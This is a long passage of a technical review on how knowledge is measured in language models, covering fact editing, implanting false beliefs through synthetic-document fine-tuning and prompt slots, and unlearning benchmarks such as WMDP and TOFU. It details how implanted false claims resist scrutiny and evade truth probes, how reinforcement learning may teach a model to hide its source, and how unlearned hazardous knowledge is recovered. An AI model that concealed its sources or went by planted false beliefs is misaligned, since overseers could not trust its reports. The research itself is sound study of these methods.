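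Logical generalization stayed at about a third even with the linking facts in view, plausibly because the model had not connected the facts to each other. After an edit that made Donald Trump president, a model might still name Jill Biden as first lady. A person would work out the first lady from the president's marriage, but a language model may have learned her name as a separate fact, so changing the president need not change its answer about the first lady. This problem should be worst for popular subjects, since training text states so many facts about them directly. That fits Cohen and colleagues' finding that ROME's logical generalization on GPT-J was 53.8% for random subjects and 5.5% for popular ones, though they attribute the gap to the larger number of facts that an edit to a popular subject affects.

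Dong and colleagues asked their models to rate candidate rules stated in words, such as that a person's mother is the spouse of that person's father, and kept the ones that a model rated as true or usually true. But a model can rate a rule as true and still not apply it, so the rating is weak evidence that the model's stored facts depend on one another in that way.

### A baseline on unedited facts

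To separate the three explanations, researchers need to know how the model handles similar questions about facts that nobody has edited. Three checks on the unedited model would help:

| If propagation fails because | Two-step questions about unedited facts | Pairs of unedited facts that the rule connects | Dependent questions with the new fact in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| the edit changed only a response | Mostly right | Mostly agree | Mostly right |
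| two-step reasoning is hard for the model | Often wrong | Mostly agree | Often wrong |
| the model lacks the link | Right where it memorized the answer | Often disagree | Often wrong unless the prompt states the rule |

To check the sibling rule on a pair of facts, a tester asks the model for Prince's siblings and for Tyka Nelson's, then sees whether each answer includes the other person. If the model often names a sibling in only one direction, the same failure after an edit reveals little about the edit.

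How to interpret an edited model's score depends on how well the unedited model does on comparable questions. Suppose an edited model answers 25% of two-step questions in line with the new facts. If the unedited model correctly answers 60% of comparable questions whose two component facts it can state, the edited facts work less than half as well as ordinary ones. If it correctly answers only 30%, the edited facts work nearly as well as ordinary ones, and the low score mostly reflects weak reasoning.

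Gao and colleagues included part of this baseline in MQuAKE-CF by dropping cases with questions that Qwen3-32B could not answer from its original knowledge. The unedited model scored 100% by construction, so the form of the questions is unlikely to explain AlphaEdit's score of 17.6%. But a model can answer a two-step question in one step if it has memorized the result, so a better comparison uses questions whose parts are unlikely to have appeared together in the training text.

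### What ought to follow from an edit

All these scores rest on the assumption that an edit has a correct set of consequences. Hase and colleagues (2024) object that the correct consequences of a counterfactual edit are often undetermined. Cohen and colleagues list the language spoken in Rome among the facts that should change if an edit moves the city to France. But the edit doesn't specify how Rome came to be in France, and if the city had changed hands recently, its people might still speak Italian.

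The Prince example has the same problem. Cohen and colleagues use Prince's mother as an example of a fact that should stay the same when he gains a sibling. But to illustrate how they generate questions, they give the rule that a person's mother is also the mother of that person's sibling, which would change Prince's mother to Carminowe's. The example and the rule conflict unless the two men already share a mother, and the edit doesn't determine whose mother should change. Dong and colleagues describe the same ambiguity for fathers: if Alice gains a sibling, either Alice's father or the sibling's could change, depending on who adopted whom.

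The objection applies to both kinds of test. A model may fail a convergent test because it revised its beliefs in a different but equally reasonable way, and some changes scored as disturbance on a discriminant test may be legitimate revisions.

One reply is to supply the missing context. Gao and colleagues present each new fact within a story that explains how the change came about, and a story about an adoption would determine whose father changes. Another reply is to allow more than one outcome. ChainEdit's rules can record both possible updates and leave the choice to the user. A scorer could similarly accept either father, provided that the model gives both siblings the same one. Researchers can also test only the consequences that hold however the change came about. For example, if Carminowe is now a sibling of Prince, then Prince is a sibling of Carminowe, and Prince Roger Nelson has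 the same siblings as Prince.

Realistic edits avoid much of the difficulty, because a company that appoints a new chief executive keeps its headquarters and its slogan. The objection therefore does little to excuse AlphaEdit's 4.3% on FictBio. It may be more relevant to fine-tuning, which scored 86.5% on FictBio's dependent questions but 23.7% on MQuAKE-CF's. One MQuAKE-CF edit makes Swedish the official language of Japan, and a model that declines to build on a claim that implausible may be reasoning well. Implausibility may not explain the whole gap, though, because MQuAKE-CF questions can also require several edited facts at once. An experiment that needs a real change of belief should start with a claim the model could accept.

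## Implanting beliefs by training on synthetic documents

Synthetic document fine-tuning gives a false claim the kind of support that true claims have in a model's training data. Researchers use one language model to write thousands of articles, reports and textbook passages that treat the claim as true, then train another model on them. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) implanted 24 false claims this way and compared the method with prompting and AlphaEdit. They wanted to measure belief depth, which is how much an implanted claim behaves like a fact the model learned in pretraining.

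### From one claim to 40,000 documents

For each claim, the method starts with a description, several paragraphs long, of a world in which the claim is true. The description includes background, supporting evidence and consequences, so it answers some of the questions that a one-line edit leaves open. For example, if the claim is that gravity weakens faster with distance, the description can specify whether a year on Earth is still the same length.

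A language model then proposes types of document, such as news stories and academic papers, generates ideas for each type, writes the documents and revises them. This produced 40,000 documents per claim, each about 500 tokens long, for roughly $80. Slocum and colleagues mixed them with 40,000 ordinary web texts and fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, an open chat model, to predict the text, as in pretraining. Without the web texts, the model tended to bring up the claim when answering unrelated questions.

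For the prompting method, they had Claude write 20 persuasive system prompts (instructions that precede a conversation) and used the most effective one. For AlphaEdit, they broke each description into single-sentence facts and edited those. This is a hard test for AlphaEdit, which works best when the subject and object are short. Sentences with enough context to make sense alone often had long subjects and objects, which made the key that the edit relies on less distinct. Adding more rewordings of each fact did not help consistently.

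The claims fall into four grades of plausibility:

| Grade | Claims | Example | What it contradicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Egregious | 9 | Gravity follows an inverse cube law. | Basic knowledge |
| Subtle | 5 | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane. | Technical knowledge |
| Before the cutoff | 5 | The golfer Dustin Johnson turned down LIV Golf in 2022. | Reports of a recent event |
| After the cutoff | 5 | The uprising against Syria's government in December 2024 failed. | Nothing in the training data |

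The cutoff is the date when the model's original training data ends. Results for the last grade are the least informative, because the unaltered model already tended to agree with those claims. It also refused to answer roughly half of the open questions about them, compared with 20% after document training, and the scores leave out refusals.

### Using the claim

The first family of measures tests generality, or whether the model uses a claim when nobody asks about it. One of the egregious claims is that bakers normally bake cakes at 450°F, when the usual temperature is 350°F. A test might have the model write code for a smart oven (a downstream task), answer a question about safety rules in commercial bakeries (causal implications), or roughly estimate what bakeries spend on maintaining equipment, since hotter ovens wear out sooner. These tests resemble the composition questions in RippleEdits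 but are further removed from the claim. Another model judges whether each answer fits the false account or the true one, and the scores exclude ambiguous answers.

Prompted and document-trained models did well on all three tests, though less well on egregious claims. Models edited with AlphaEdit did poorly. Document training also worked when the questions were in Spanish, Russian, Arabic or Korean, although all the documents were in English.

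The numerical estimates are harder to interpret than the other two tests. In one example, the false claim was that traders unconsciously favor prices that match Fibonacci ratios, and the models were asked to estimate the tuition revenue of graduate programs combining psychology and finance. The document-trained model cited the false theory as a source of demand and estimated $66 million. The prompted model also cited it but estimated $23 million, almost the same as the $23.4 million from the AlphaEdit model, which did not mention the theory. The judge checks for specific false details, so the prompted model's answer could count as belief even if the claim did not affect its estimate.

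### Defending the claim

The second family tests robustness. Slocum and colleagues told each model that someone had just trained it on something false and that it should answer from common sense and first principles. This warning reduced agreement with the false claims only slightly in document-trained models but substantially in prompted ones. For example, Kansas voters rejected an amendment in August 2022 that would have removed abortion rights from the state constitution. A document-trained model still said that the amendment had passed by 52% to 48%, while the prompted and AlphaEdit models gave the true result.

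This comparison is somewhat biased toward document training, because a new instruction can override an earlier one and the prompted model may have just followed the latest.

In another test, the model had to find what was false in a text that supported the claim. In a third, it had to defend the claim against another model over four turns. Document-trained models usually failed to find the falsehood and kept defending the claim in the debate, except on some egregious claims. Prompted models often abandoned the claim.

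Slocum and colleagues implanted six claims in Qwen3-32B, then tried four ways of making it reason for longer and look for contradictions. None consistently reduced its belief in the claims, up to about 1,200 tokens of reasoning, after which the model repeated itself. The model changed its position during its reasoning in at most 10% of cases. The researchers caution that models may never have learned to use extra reasoning to question what they know. A positive control would help, such as a weakly held claim that the model does abandon after longer reasoning.

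### Reading the claim from the activations

The third family uses probes, simple classifiers meant to distinguish true statements from false ones using a model's activations. Slocum and colleagues trained one on 200 statements about the categories of real things, such as whether a named airline is a company, and applied it to the implanted claims. They counted a success only if the probe classified the false claim as true and the real fact as false. By this measure, both prompting and document training worked well, except on the most egregious claims.

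The researchers also ran a stricter test of whether any probe of this kind could separate implanted falsehoods from truths. They implanted 20 false and 20 true claims in a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, and added 20 facts they had not implanted. For each of these 60 topics, they trained a probe on the other 59 and tested it on the one left out. The probes caught most of the falsehoods, but missed every after-cutoff claim and three of the five before-cutoff claims that document training had implanted.

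The model may still believe an implanted false claim that the probe detects, because the probe may have responded to a quirk of the synthetic documents. Words of surprise appeared much more often in these documents than in ordinary web text, and the probe relied partly on features that respond to normality. True claims were implanted with the same kind of documents to control for such quirks, but they may not have matched the false claims in how surprising they sounded.

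### What the measures respond to

| Measure | Prompting | AlphaEdit | Document training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks, implications and estimates | Strong, weaker on egregious claims | Weak | Strong, weaker on egregious claims |
| Scrutiny and debate | Often gives way | Weak | Holds, except on some egregious claims |
| Ordinary probe | Reads most claims as true | Weak | Reads most claims as true |
| Stricter probe | Detects the falsehoods | Detects the falsehoods | Misses most of the recent events |

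When document training implants a plausible claim, most of these measures shift in the same direction. They use evidence as different as code, arguments and activations, so a quirk of one question format is unlikely to explain the agreement. When a prompt supplies the claim instead, the model still uses it in tasks and the ordinary probe still classifies it as true, but the model often abandons it when challenged. At least one of these measures must therefore respond to something other than a settled belief.

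A model might score well on tests of belief because it is role-playing. *How can you tell if you've instilled a false belief in your LLM?* argues that current measures cannot distinguish a model that believes a claim from one that acts as if it does. Slocum and colleagues partly answered this by telling an unaltered model to pretend that the false claims were true. It scored well on open questions and on questions with two options, but poorly when they also told it to scrutinize its reasoning. They knew the model was pretending because they had told it to, so this check does not depend on a second test of belief. Belief may well affect scores on open and two-option questions, which is all that the realist definition requires, but going along with a claim affects them too.

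Slocum and colleagues also trained a model on paraphrases of the original description instead of varied documents. Scores on direct questions hardly changed, but the model used the claim much less in tasks and estimates, so direct questions alone would not have revealed the difference.

A control also showed that one apparent failure of the implanted beliefs mostly reflected how readily models accept search results. When a simulated web search gave document-trained models a true account, they agreed with the false claim substantially less, which could suggest that the belief was shallow. But when the search returned the false account, the unaltered model shifted toward it to a similar extent for most kinds of claim.

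If document training passed the tests of use, scrutiny and representation but did not change a model's score on a history exam, we would suspect the exam. If the score did not change after AlphaEdit, we would suspect the edit instead.

### The false law of gravity

Slocum and colleagues trained a model on synthetic documents that stated a false inverse cube law of gravity, F = Gm₁m₂/r³, under which doubling the distance between two bodies cuts the force to an eighth instead of a quarter. The model used the law to solve physics problems, and the law also affected its estimate of how likely astronomers are to find planets around other stars. But when asked to criticize a text that stated the law, the model correctly identified the law as false.

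The wording of the critique question can't be the whole explanation. The question implies that something in the text is wrong, so a model with a single belief might pick out the law just to have an answer, and the critique would then measure that belief badly. But the Kansas model behaved differently when given the same kind of question. It raised a muddled objection about when an abortion ban took effect, then repeated that the amendment had passed.

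The belief might also be weak. Solving a problem may require only a little confidence in the law, while defending the law against criticism requires more. The two tests would then measure the same attribute at different levels of difficulty, and the model's problem solving should also reflect every claim it still held after criticism.

Alternatively, training may have created a disposition to calculate with the new law while leaving intact a disposition to recognize the old one as correct. Jain and colleagues found something similar in small models, where fine-tuning usually made a small change on top of an existing capability without removing it. *How can you tell if you've instilled a false belief in your LLM?* takes a similar view, that language models have a collection of belief-like tendencies instead of crisp beliefs.

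A reverse case, in which a model affirms a claim but doesn't act on it, would help decide between these explanations. Højmark and Scheurer (2026) describe this as one of their biggest problems in *Practical learnings from synthetic document finetuning*. Their models, mainly gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, recalled implanted facts well when asked directly, but the facts often had no effect on the models' reasoning or actions in later tasks. A single scale of belief strength can't easily explain both patterns, since using a claim would have to be easier than affirming it in one case and harder in the other. The comparison is loose, because the models and claims differ and recalling a fact is easier than defending it. Højmark and Scheurer also attribute their problem to salience, meaning that the model has learned the fact but the task doesn't prompt it to recall it.

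Two dispositions seem to explain the gravity case better. If so, a set of physics problems and a fault-finding test could each be valid for a different attribute, and the question "does the model believe the law?" would have no single answer.

Højmark and Scheurer's remedies make their models more useful but less informative about belief. They wrote documents closer to the eventual task, so a model that would later revise code in a particular programming language was trained on documents about regulations for that language. Putting the evaluation's prompts at the start of the training documents helped most, but it made some models much worse as chat assistants. Success on the task may then show only that the model learned to produce the fact after that prompt. ROME's efficacy score has a similar limitation, because it measures whether the model gives the new answer to the prompt used for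 the edit.

### Beliefs supplied in the prompt

Document training normally requires a new model for every claim or set of claims. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, tried to avoid this by training one model to accept whatever claim appears in a marked slot in its prompt. Each training document followed a slot containing the claim it supported. The researchers then put new claims in the slot and measured how often the model acted on them without naming the prompt as its source. On simple questions, this belief rate rose from 0.09 for the original Qwen3-8B to 0.86 after training on 10,000 claims.

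Their main version, trained on about 1,000 claims, came close to separate document-trained models on causal implications and numerical estimates for claims about matters before the cutoff. It did worse on practical tasks, where it cited the prompt more often, and when challenged. A larger model, Qwen3.6-27B, acted on the claims about 90% of the time, but at most 20% of the time without citing the prompt, so its measured acceptance of the claims depends heavily on whether responses that cite the prompt are counted.

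The slot method did less collateral damage than training on each false claim separately. Sutradhar and Roger asked models whether invented things, such as a mineral called orrenite, were real. The original model gave "real" an average probability of 0.8%. This rose to 34.3% after document training on a single false claim and to 11.6% with the slot method. Document training is a fat-handed way to change one belief, because it also makes a model more likely to treat invented things as real, even ones the documents never mentioned.

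Sutradhar and Roger next used reinforcement learning to reward the model for acting on a claim without mentioning the slot. Belief rates rose, and on some tests they matched those of separately trained models. But the reward was nearly the same as the measure of belief, so the model may only have learned to stop citing its source, as they acknowledge.

They therefore looked for disbelief in the activations with the Jacobian lens, a refinement of the logit lens. They decoded the ten most prominent words at each middle layer and counted words such as "false" and "wrong." Just after a false claim in the slot, the count averaged 0.534 in the original model and 0.013 in the slot-trained model, about the same as after a true claim. The slot-trained model had not yet undergone reinforcement learning, so the reward for hiding the source cannot explain this drop. However, the training also lowered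 the count for false statements outside the slot, from 1.74 to between 0.31 and 0.34, so part of the drop inside the slot may reflect a weaker tendency to register falsehood in general.

Lens readings matched behavior when Sutradhar and Roger compared models. After two rebuttals from a user, the original model still maintained the false claim in 0.6% of conversations, the slot-trained model in 47%, and the model with reinforcement learning in 55%. But across 80 claims within the slot-trained model, the lens reading had almost no correlation (0.03) with how often the model maintained each claim. With reinforcement learning, the correlation was −0.37, in the expected direction. The lens readings for trained models were all low, which leaves little variation to correlate. Even so, the lens provides much better evidence that training changed how a model treats claims in the slot than evidence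 of which claims the model will defend.

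## Unlearning and the fall in knowledge scores

Unlearning starts with two collections of text or questions, a forget set of what the model should lose and a retain set of what it should keep. The ideal result is the model that developers would have produced by training from scratch without the forget set. Xu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*, point out that exact unlearning requires the model to match such retrained models themselves, not just their answers to a finite list of prompts. Retraining a large model usually costs too much, so researchers rely on test scores instead.

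An ideal unlearned model would still score above zero on the forget set. In *FAME*, Savelli, La Quatra and colleagues (2025) taught a small Llama model about invented actors and trained a reference model without the actors in the forget set. On questions about those actors, the fully taught model scored 79.5 and the reference model 29.2 on a measure of overlap with the correct answers. The reference model wrote fluent sentences with the wrong details, such as a birth date in 1984 instead of 1987. A model trained to say that it didn't know scored 0.1. Savelli and colleagues note that such refusals can themselves reveal that a model has seen the facts.

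### What the training changes

Most methods adjust the weights to minimize a loss with two parts:

L = L_forget + λL_retain

L_retain penalizes changes on the retain set, and λ sets how much that counts. The methods differ mainly in L_forget.

Gradient ascent reverses ordinary training. If x is a question in the forget set and y is its answer, then

L_forget = E[log p(y | x)]

where p is the probability that the model assigns to the answer and E is the average over the forget set. Minimizing this makes those exact words less probable. Because the logarithm has no lower limit, training can keep pushing after the words have become very improbable, and the whole model may collapse. In Savelli and colleagues' small model, gradient ascent brought the forget score down to 34.7, close to the reference model's 29.2. But the score on the actors it should have kept fell from 80.5 to 36.3.

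*Negative Preference Optimization* (2024) introduced a more stable loss, known as NPO. It adapts a method that trains models to prefer one answer over another, but uses only the unwanted answer:

L_forget = (2/β) E[log(1 + (p(y | x) / p₀(y | x))^β)]

Here p₀ is the original model's probability and β is a positive constant. This loss cannot go below zero, and its push weakens as the answer becomes less probable. With β = 1, the push starts out as strong as gradient ascent's and falls to about 18% of that strength once the probability is a tenth of its original value.

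Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) changes the model's activations instead of targeting its output probabilities. Its full loss is

L = E‖h(x_f) − cu‖² + λE‖h(x_r) − h₀(x_r)‖²

where h gives the activations at a chosen layer, h₀ gives the original model's activations there, and x_f and x_r are texts from the forget and retain sets. The vector u is a random direction of length 1, and c sets how far along it the activations should go. The first term pushes all forget-set activations toward one arbitrary point, and the second keeps the others in place. *Forget What Comes Next* (2026) explains that if the forget-set activations all reach that point, the later layers receive the same input for each text and must respond to all of them alike.

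Gradient ascent and NPO make particular words less likely, while RMU scrambles the activations that a topic produces, so none of these losses refers directly to knowledge. Li and colleagues, who developed RMU's predecessor along with the WMDP benchmark, found that updating three layers was enough. Later layers therefore kept whatever they had stored, even if the scrambled activations no longer retrieved it.

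### What WMDP, TOFU and MUSE test

WMDP tests hazardous knowledge that a model learned in its original training. It now has 3,668 multiple-choice questions, according to the counts in *ICCU* (2026). Researchers rarely have a reference model trained without the hazardous material, so they usually aim to lower the model's score to 25%, the rate expected from guessing.

A model could lose all the hazardous knowledge and still score above the 25% expected from random guessing. *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* (2026) judged that 20 of 128 sampled cybersecurity questions did not test dangerous knowledge. If a model that originally scored 58% kept that accuracy on those 20 and guessed randomly on the rest, it would score (108 × 0.25 + 20 × 0.58)/128, or about 30%. A model can also guess some answers from the length or wording of the options.

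In *TOFU*, Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024) avoided the problem of a missing reference model by inventing the knowledge to be removed. Researchers fine-tune a model on 20 questions about each of 200 invented authors, then try to remove 1%, 5% or 10% of the authors. They can also train a reference model without those authors. The benchmark's "forget quality" measures how closely the unlearned model resembles the reference model, and "model utility" measures what the unlearned model still knows about other authors and the world. None of the methods that Maini and colleagues tested was effective at unlearning. *Reversing the Forget-Retain Objectives* (2024) found that several methods produced answers that overlapped with the correct ones much less than the reference model's answers did, which suggests that the methods' answers were mostly nonsense.

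*MUSE* (2024) tests the removal of longer texts, taken from the Harry Potter books and BBC News. Its six criteria include whether the model can still recite the text, whether it can answer questions about the content, whether its behavior reveals that it trained on the text, and whether it keeps its other abilities. GPT-4 wrote the questions from excerpts and was instructed to avoid any that could be answered from common knowledge. Testing recitation and content separately is useful because a model that no longer recites a passage may still answer questions about it correctly.

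### Scores before and after

The table shows Zephyr-7B's accuracy before and after RMU. The figures are from Li and colleagues' later results, as reprinted in *Position* (Thaker, Hu and colleagues, 2024).

| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| WMDP biosecurity | 63.7% | 31.2% |
| WMDP cybersecurity | 44.0% | 28.2% |
| WMDP chemistry | 45.8% | 45.8% |
| MMLU, all subjects | 58.1% | 57.1% |
| MMLU, college biology | 68.1% | 63.2% |
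| MMLU, virology | 52.4% | 25.9% |

Li and colleagues did not try to remove chemistry knowledge, so the chemistry score should have stayed steady in a discriminant test, and it did. RMU's predecessor pushed activations in a direction meant to represent ignorance, which was computed by contrasting "You are a novice" prompts with "You are an expert" prompts. RMU used a random direction instead and lowered the biosecurity score about as much, which suggests that the fall came from disrupting the activations rather than from making them resemble a novice's.

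Results from 2026 vary widely. *Null-Space Constrained Low-Rank Adaptation for Response-Specified Large Language Model Unlearning* (2026) compared several methods with its own:

| Method | WMDP biosecurity | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| None | 63.6% | 57.7% |
| Gradient ascent | 24.0% | 26.9% |
| NPO | 24.7% | 23.3% |
| RMU | 24.7% | 23.0% |
| The paper's own method | 27.3% | 56.5% |

The first three methods brought both scores down to about the guessing rate, so their biosecurity results are not evidence of selective forgetting. RMU had barely changed MMLU scores in Li and colleagues' experiment, so its effects must depend heavily on how researchers apply it. The paper's own method produced the pattern expected from a valid benchmark, but it trains the model to give prepared safe responses, which could change how the model expresses the knowledge without removing it.

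*Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection* (2026) obtained the same pattern without changing any weights. Redirecting Zephyr-7B's activations while it ran lowered its cybersecurity score from 43.1% to 26.5%, but its MMLU score only from 58.9% to 58.1%. Since the weights still stored everything they had before, a fall to the guessing rate with a steady control score cannot show that knowledge has left the weights.

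The choice of forget set can also keep scores from falling. In *From Domains to Instances* (2026), RMU lowered Llama-3-8B's biosecurity score by only 1%, to 70.4%, when it used one set of synthetic forget texts built from keywords. Such a result is a reason to doubt the forget set before doubting the benchmark.

### The same fact in another form

In *LLM Unlearning Should Be Form-Independent*, Ye, Zhang and Wu (2025) trained models to forget a total of 200 famous people and tested the same knowledge in different forms. Multiple-choice and fill-in-the-blank items covered the same facts. Another set repeated the plain questions but required the model to spell out its answer character by character. The table shows how far the probability of the correct answer fell in Llama-3-8B, in percent. The first number is for people the model should forget, and the second is for people it should remember.

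| Training | Plain question | Fill in the blank | Multiple choice | Spelled out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 42 / 8 | 49 / 21 | 20 / 8 | 15 / 4 |
| NPO | 47 / 6 | 53 / 21 | 20 / 7 | 17 / 5 |
| Refusal training | 58 / 48 | 34 / 29 | 6 / 5 | 19 / 14 |
| Preference for refusals | 49 / 33 | 27 / 20 | 4 / 1 | 12 / 6 |

Refusal training, which teaches answers such as "I don't know," caused the largest fall in scores on plain questions about the people the model was meant to forget, but most of that fall must reflect a new habit of declining questions. Scores fell almost as much for people the model should remember, and hardly at all on multiple-choice items. Both kinds of refusal training also barely affected scores on MMLU, which is multiple-choice, but clearly lowered them on TriviaQA, which asks open questions. A multiple-choice control would therefore have missed the habit.

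Gradient ascent and NPO were more selective, but they worked less well when the answer used tokens that the training had not suppressed. Training can make "1947" unlikely as Stephen King's birth year without making the letter A less likely, and A may stand for 1947 in a multiple-choice test. Guessing also limits how far a multiple-choice score can fall, but it doesn't explain the small effect of refusal training. If the items had four options, guessing would score about 25%, so the score could have dropped by about 46 points from 71.5%, but it dropped by 4 points.

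WMDP's four options can also hide what the training changed. *Leak@k* (2025) added a fifth option, "Sorry, I don't know the answer", to the biosecurity questions. The original model chose it 12.4% of the time, the RMU model 62.5% and the NPO model 94.2%. A model that had lost the knowledge should choose it too, so the result doesn't show whether the unlearned models lost the knowledge or still have it and decline to answer. But it does show that the usual format makes the NPO model choose among answers it would almost always avoid if it could.

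In *Forgetting Similar Samples*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained models on target questions and answers along with 50 paraphrases of each, then unlearned only the originals. With most methods, the models could still answer many of the paraphrased questions. A model retrained without the originals would also have learned the facts from the paraphrases, so this isn't clearly a failure. The researchers therefore also trained models on the originals alone. After unlearning, these models still answered the paraphrased questions better than they had before learning the facts. Here, a model retrained without the originals would never have been trained on the facts, so the remaining knowledge counts as incomplete forgetting.

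### The same fact in another language

In *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs*, Xiang, Ohrimenko and colleagues (2026) translated TOFU into four more languages. They taught Qwen2.5-7B about TOFU's authors in one language, then used the same language or another to train it to forget 1% of them by preferring "I don't know" answers. Another model judged whether each answer meant the same as the correct one. The table shows scores in the language used for teaching and how many points they changed.

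| Taught and tested in | Score before | Unlearned in the same language | Unlearned in English | Unlearned in German | Unlearned in Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 93 | −90 | | −17 | −7 |
| German | 90 | −86 | −41 | | −3 |
| Russian | 95 | −90 | −10 | −11 | −6 |
| Turkish | 99 | −95 | −55 | −29 | −17 |
| Chinese | 82 | −77 | 0 | +2 | |

Someone who made the English-taught model unlearn the facts in English, then tested it in English, would conclude that it had forgotten almost all of them. If the unlearning had been done in Chinese, the English score would have dropped by only 7 points, with a margin of error of 9.

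Scores in languages other than the one used for teaching are less informative because they were already low before unlearning. The English-taught model, for example, scored only 11 on German questions. When Xiang and colleagues told it to answer those questions in English, its score rose by 61 points, so it had learned most of the answers but could not express them in German.

*Uncovering the Potential Risks in Unlearning* (Hwang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) reports an apparent loss of knowledge produced by the scoring rule. The researchers taught Qwen2 facts about 40 invented people in five languages until its recall was nearly perfect, then applied gradient ascent to English questions only. Exact-match scores on the forget set fell to zero in English, German, Korean and Russian. Scores for the people the model should have remembered also fell to zero, apart from 1% in Korean in one version.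 The model was answering in Chinese, and when ChatGPT judged the content regardless of language, it marked between 36% and 64% of the forget-set answers and at least 90% of the others as correct.

The figures of 36% to 64% may overstate what the model remembered. Some answers were easy to guess, since gender had two possible values and religion three, and there was no reference model for estimating how often guesses would be right. But a knowledge score of zero was clearly wrong, and the collapse in the control scores was a sign that the score might be unreliable.

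### Why a fall in one form points to the measurement pathway

If unlearning lowers a model's score on plain questions but not on multiple-choice items about the same facts, this suggests that the knowledge remains. In that case, the score on plain questions must have fallen because of a part of the measurement that the two tests don't share, such as willingness to answer, the tokens in the answer, the language or the scoring rule.

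The training may instead have weakened the knowledge, leaving the model able to recognize an answer but not to produce it. This would explain why multiple-choice scores fall least after refusal training. But gradient ascent lowered Llama's score by 42% on plain questions and by only 15% when the model had to spell out the answers to the same questions. Both tasks require the model to produce the answer, so weakened knowledge does not explain the difference.

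Another possibility is that the model stores partly separate associations for different forms of a question. This is plausible given earlier evidence that a model learns to retrieve facts in different formats at very different points in its training. Unlearning might then remove real knowledge, but only the part used for one form of question. If so, knowledge of a fact is not a single attribute, and a benchmark with one question format measures something narrower than its name suggests.

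### Weak measures of progress

Thaker and colleagues argue that unlearning benchmarks are weak measures of progress and can be misleading. They surveyed 72 unlearning papers from 2024 and found that 82% tested models on separate forget and retain questions. A method can score well on such tests by detecting whether a question is a forget or a retain question.

To show this, they combined two TOFU questions into one prompt, one about an author the model should forget and one about an author it should remember. A retrained model invented an answer to the first and answered the second correctly. A model trained to refuse answered neither. In one example, ECO, which uses a classifier to detect forget-set questions, answered both correctly, including the one it should have blocked.

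They also replaced one wrong option in ordinary MMLU questions with "SARS-CoV-2," a term common in WMDP's forget texts, and left the right answer in place. The original model's accuracy generally rose, but the RMU model's overall accuracy dropped by 28%, to near the guessing rate. RMU had apparently trained the model to fail when certain words appeared, whether or not the question required hazardous knowledge.

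Their other main objection is that researchers can fit a method to the test. They wrote a filter that searched each TOFU question and answer for the full name of an author to forget and replaced the answer with an apology if it found one. The filter blocked at least 99.7% of the forget questions and none of the retain questions, with no change to the model. On WMDP, ECO's classifier had learned to rely on the word "college," which the testing software included in its introduction to many MMLU questions but no WMDP questions. Without the introductions, the classifier's accuracy fell to 37%, worse than chance.

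The filter shows that a perfect forgetting score on TOFU is possible even when the model has forgotten nothing, so a lower score is not enough to conclude that knowledge was lost. TOFU's questions may still measure knowledge of the authors. Teaching a model about the authors raises its score, and on the realist definition a valid test may respond to other things as well. A developer who only wants to keep certain answers from users may not need to know whether the knowledge is gone, and Thaker and colleagues accept that filters can work well for that purpose.

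## Knowledge recovered after unlearning

When a score falls after unlearning, researchers can check whether the knowledge is gone by trying to recover it. A model's stored knowledge is the information encoded in its weights, and its accessible knowledge is the part that ordinary questioning brings out. If correct answers return without being retaught, the model must still have stored the knowledge when its score was low.

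### Retraining on other facts

If an unlearned model's score rises quickly when it is retrained on the forgotten facts, the facts may have survived in its weights, or the model may simply be learning them again. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, avoided this problem by using facts that reveal nothing about one another. Knowing that Pac-Man came out in 1980, for example, doesn't help anyone work out that Juan Carlos I became king of Spain in 1975. They made a model unlearn a set of such facts, retrained it on four fifths of them and tested it on the remaining fifth. Retraining might bring back the remaining facts if unlearning had only taught the model to withhold facts of this kind, but it could not if unlearning had erased them.

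Their main model was Llama 3 8B, and they used four sets of facts: dates of twentieth-century events, MMLU questions, WMDP questions on biosecurity and cybersecurity, and the birth years of invented people. Many WMDP questions overlap, so they kept only 785 of 3,260. They compared RMU with two other methods, gradient ascent balanced by ordinary training on a retain set, and training on wrong answers. In the main results, accuracy on the retain set fell by no more than 5%. They then calculated

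recovery rate = accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining / accuracy of the original model after the same retraining

with both accuracies measured on the facts left out of the retraining. For knowledge from pretraining, the recovery rate was at least 88% for every method. Retraining also restored most of the lost WMDP accuracy in the RMU version of Zephyr-7B that Li and colleagues had released. The simple classifiers that Li and colleagues used to look for hidden knowledge can therefore miss a great deal.

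Even when Deeb and Roger applied the unlearning method RMU strongly enough to reduce accuracy on the retain set to 25%, retraining recovered most of the event dates.

They also built a positive control, a model that they knew still contained the knowledge it appeared to have lost. They taught it invented birth years by training only the first half of its layers, until it answered 98% correctly. Then they applied unlearning only to the second half, leaving the layers that had learned the birth years unchanged. Accuracy on the forgotten birth years fell to 35%, and retraining on some of them raised it to 83%. The method can evidently detect hidden knowledge, at least when it is hidden in this way.

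### Telling recovery from fresh learning

Retraining can raise a test score without recovering any of the unlearned knowledge. The model may learn the question format, or learn that the correct dates tend to fall in certain decades. To measure this effect, researchers need a control model that never had the knowledge and goes through the same retraining.

In an invented example, a model scores 65% before unlearning, 27% after it, and 57% after retraining on other facts. The share of the loss that came back is

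(57 − 27) / (65 − 27) = 30/38 = 79%.

A model that never had the knowledge reaches 30% after the same retraining. Retraining alone can therefore explain a score of up to 30%, and the corrected figure is

(57 − 30) / (65 − 30) = 27/35 = 77%.

The correction is small because the control's accuracy stayed close to the 25% expected from guessing on four-choice questions. If it had reached 50%, the uncorrected figure would still be 79%, but the corrected figure would be 7/15, or 47%.

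The choice of formula matters most when unlearning has worked. The table uses the same invented figures and assumes that retraining leaves the original model at 65%. In the last column, the unlearned model does no better after retraining than the control.

| Measure | Score returns to 57% | Score returns to 30% |
|---|---|---|
| Deeb and Roger's recovery rate | 88% | 46% |
| Share of the loss recovered | 79% | 8% |
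| Corrected for the control | 77% | 0% |

A recovery rate of 88% is therefore less impressive than it sounds, because the same formula would give 46% for a model with no stored knowledge. The exact correction can't be calculated for the event dates or the WMDP material, because nobody had a version of Llama 3 that hadn't been trained on them.

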